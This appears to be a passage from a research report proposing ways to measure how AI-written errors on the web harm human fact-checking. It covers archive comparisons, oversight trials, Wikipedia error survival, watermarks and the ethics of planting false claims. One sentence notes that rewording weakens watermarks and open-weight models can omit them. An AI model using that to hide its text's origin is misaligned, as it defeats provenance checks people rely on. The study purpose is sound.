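Searching both collections fairly is harder. Nobody outside Google can run its current ranking on the web of 2021. A team could take both collections from Common Crawl and search them with the same software, but this would leave out the reputation signals that commercial search engines use. Adding today's Google results as a third condition would show how much those signals help. The test also can't cover events after 2021, for which there is the least human text to fall back on.

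### How much contamination harms overseers

To measure the harm itself, researchers could randomly assign people to check the same claims with one of two sets of search results. One set would contain only pages the researchers had verified. In the other, AI-written pages with real errors would replace some of those pages, in the proportion overseers actually encounter. Claims on obscure topics would need a separate analysis, because an average over all topics could hide serious harm on those topics.

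If overseers catch 70% of false claims with clean sources, an experiment needs roughly 1,400 judgements of false claims per group to reliably detect a fall to 65%, and more if each person judges many claims. An experiment of that size is affordable. A fall of one or two percentage points would suggest that contamination is currently tolerable. A large fall would show that it does serious damage, though not that errors are multiplying. The researchers should also record how confident overseers were in each judgement, since an overseer who accepts a false claim but has doubts may still look further.

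The main obstacle is choosing a realistic amount of contamination, because researchers can produce almost any result by adding enough bad pages. Yu and colleagues used original, synthetic and misleading pages for the same questions, but tested automated answers rather than human overseers. Irons and colleagues tested people, but with AI explanations instead of contaminated search results.

### The ethics of planting errors

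Planting false statements on Wikipedia would solve the hardest problem in measuring survival, because researchers would know exactly what was false and when it appeared. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on generating Wikipedia content, found seven studies that posted machine-written text to the live site and watched what editors did with it. But the researchers were testing whether the text was good enough and didn't make it false on purpose.

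Deliberate errors mislead readers and waste volunteers' time. Magnus limited the harm by following his fibs for only 48 hours, but measuring a median survival time of several years would mean leaving false claims in public for that long. An experiment on copying would be worse, because it works only if the errors spread to places where the researchers can't remove them. The invented disease bixonimania ended up in a medical journal this way.

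Researchers can avoid most of this by studying existing errors. They could find a false statement, use the page history to see when it appeared, and correct it immediately. Survival analysis can handle the lifetimes that these corrections cut short.

Researchers can also plant errors in private copies of articles. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) put errors into research manuscripts and tested whether AI reviewers noticed. One error changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5 in the introduction or abstract but left the results unchanged. Wikipedia editors could take a similar test, but people who know they are being tested probably look harder than usual.

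Supervised trials on the live site are safer, but they may produce too little data. In the Wikipedia app trial described in *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*, editors reverted too few of the descriptions to allow a meaningful comparison with human-written ones.

### Tags, watermarks and dated archives

Several of these measurements depend on knowing which text AI wrote, and detectors can get this wrong. In the test on sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, disagreed about 19 of 105 articles. Better records of where text comes from would make these measurements more reliable.

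The simplest provenance record is a tag like WikiVault's, which gives the exact edit and time, but it works only for people who use the official tool. A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's choice of words, so that a program with the right key can recognise the text later. Watermarks could make studies of exposure and survival cheaper and more accurate, but rewording weakens them, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out.

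Neither method can trace an error once a person restates it. If someone reads a wrong founding year in a chatbot's answer and types it into an article, the new sentence has no watermark, so a tracing study would still need to search for the error itself.

Dated archives require no cooperation from AI companies or writers. If a false claim appears in a web page saved in 2019, it didn't come from ChatGPT. Archives can also help show the order in which copies appeared, although a crawler sometimes saves a copy before it visits the original.

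### Which measurements would settle the most

The archive comparison should come first. It measures the combined effect of editing, source reputation and human text without anyone having to work out who wrote each page. Repeating it every year would show whether checks are getting worse, but not why.

| Rank | Measurement | What it would settle | Data that only companies hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same claims against the old and new web | Whether the web has become worse for checking | Past search rankings |
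| 2 | Copies per error | Whether errors multiply | Dates of Google Scholar entries |
| 3 | Survival of AI errors | Whether editing works | None for Wikipedia |
| 4 | AI text in consulted pages | Whether reputation protects overseers | Full logs of searches and pages read |
| 5 | Overseers' accuracy | How much harm a given level of contamination does | None |
| 6 | Errors shared by a model and a source | How many AI errors a source would confirm | Exact training data |
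| 7 | Undetected errors | A rough minimum for hidden errors | None |

The copying rate ranks second because the two views disagree about it most sharply, but distinctive errors may not spread like ordinary ones. Survival time is the other component of the reproduction number and is easier to measure. The experiment on overseers ranks below exposure because its result depends on how many bad pages people encounter. Capture–recapture ranks last because shared blind spots can hide most of what it is meant to detect, though it would be a useful addition to a survival study.

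AI companies also have records of what their chatbots told people and when. If a chatbot gave a false answer months before the claim appeared on any website, that would be good evidence that the claim started with the chatbot. At present, outsiders can only guess at this from the wording of the published text. Companies could search their logs for known errors and publish the dates and totals without revealing anyone's conversations.

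Strauss and colleagues propose that companies provide a standard record of each search, covering the query, the pages the system retrieved, how it ranked them and which it cited. They say the software for this already exists. Organisations that check claims with AI could then measure their own exposure.
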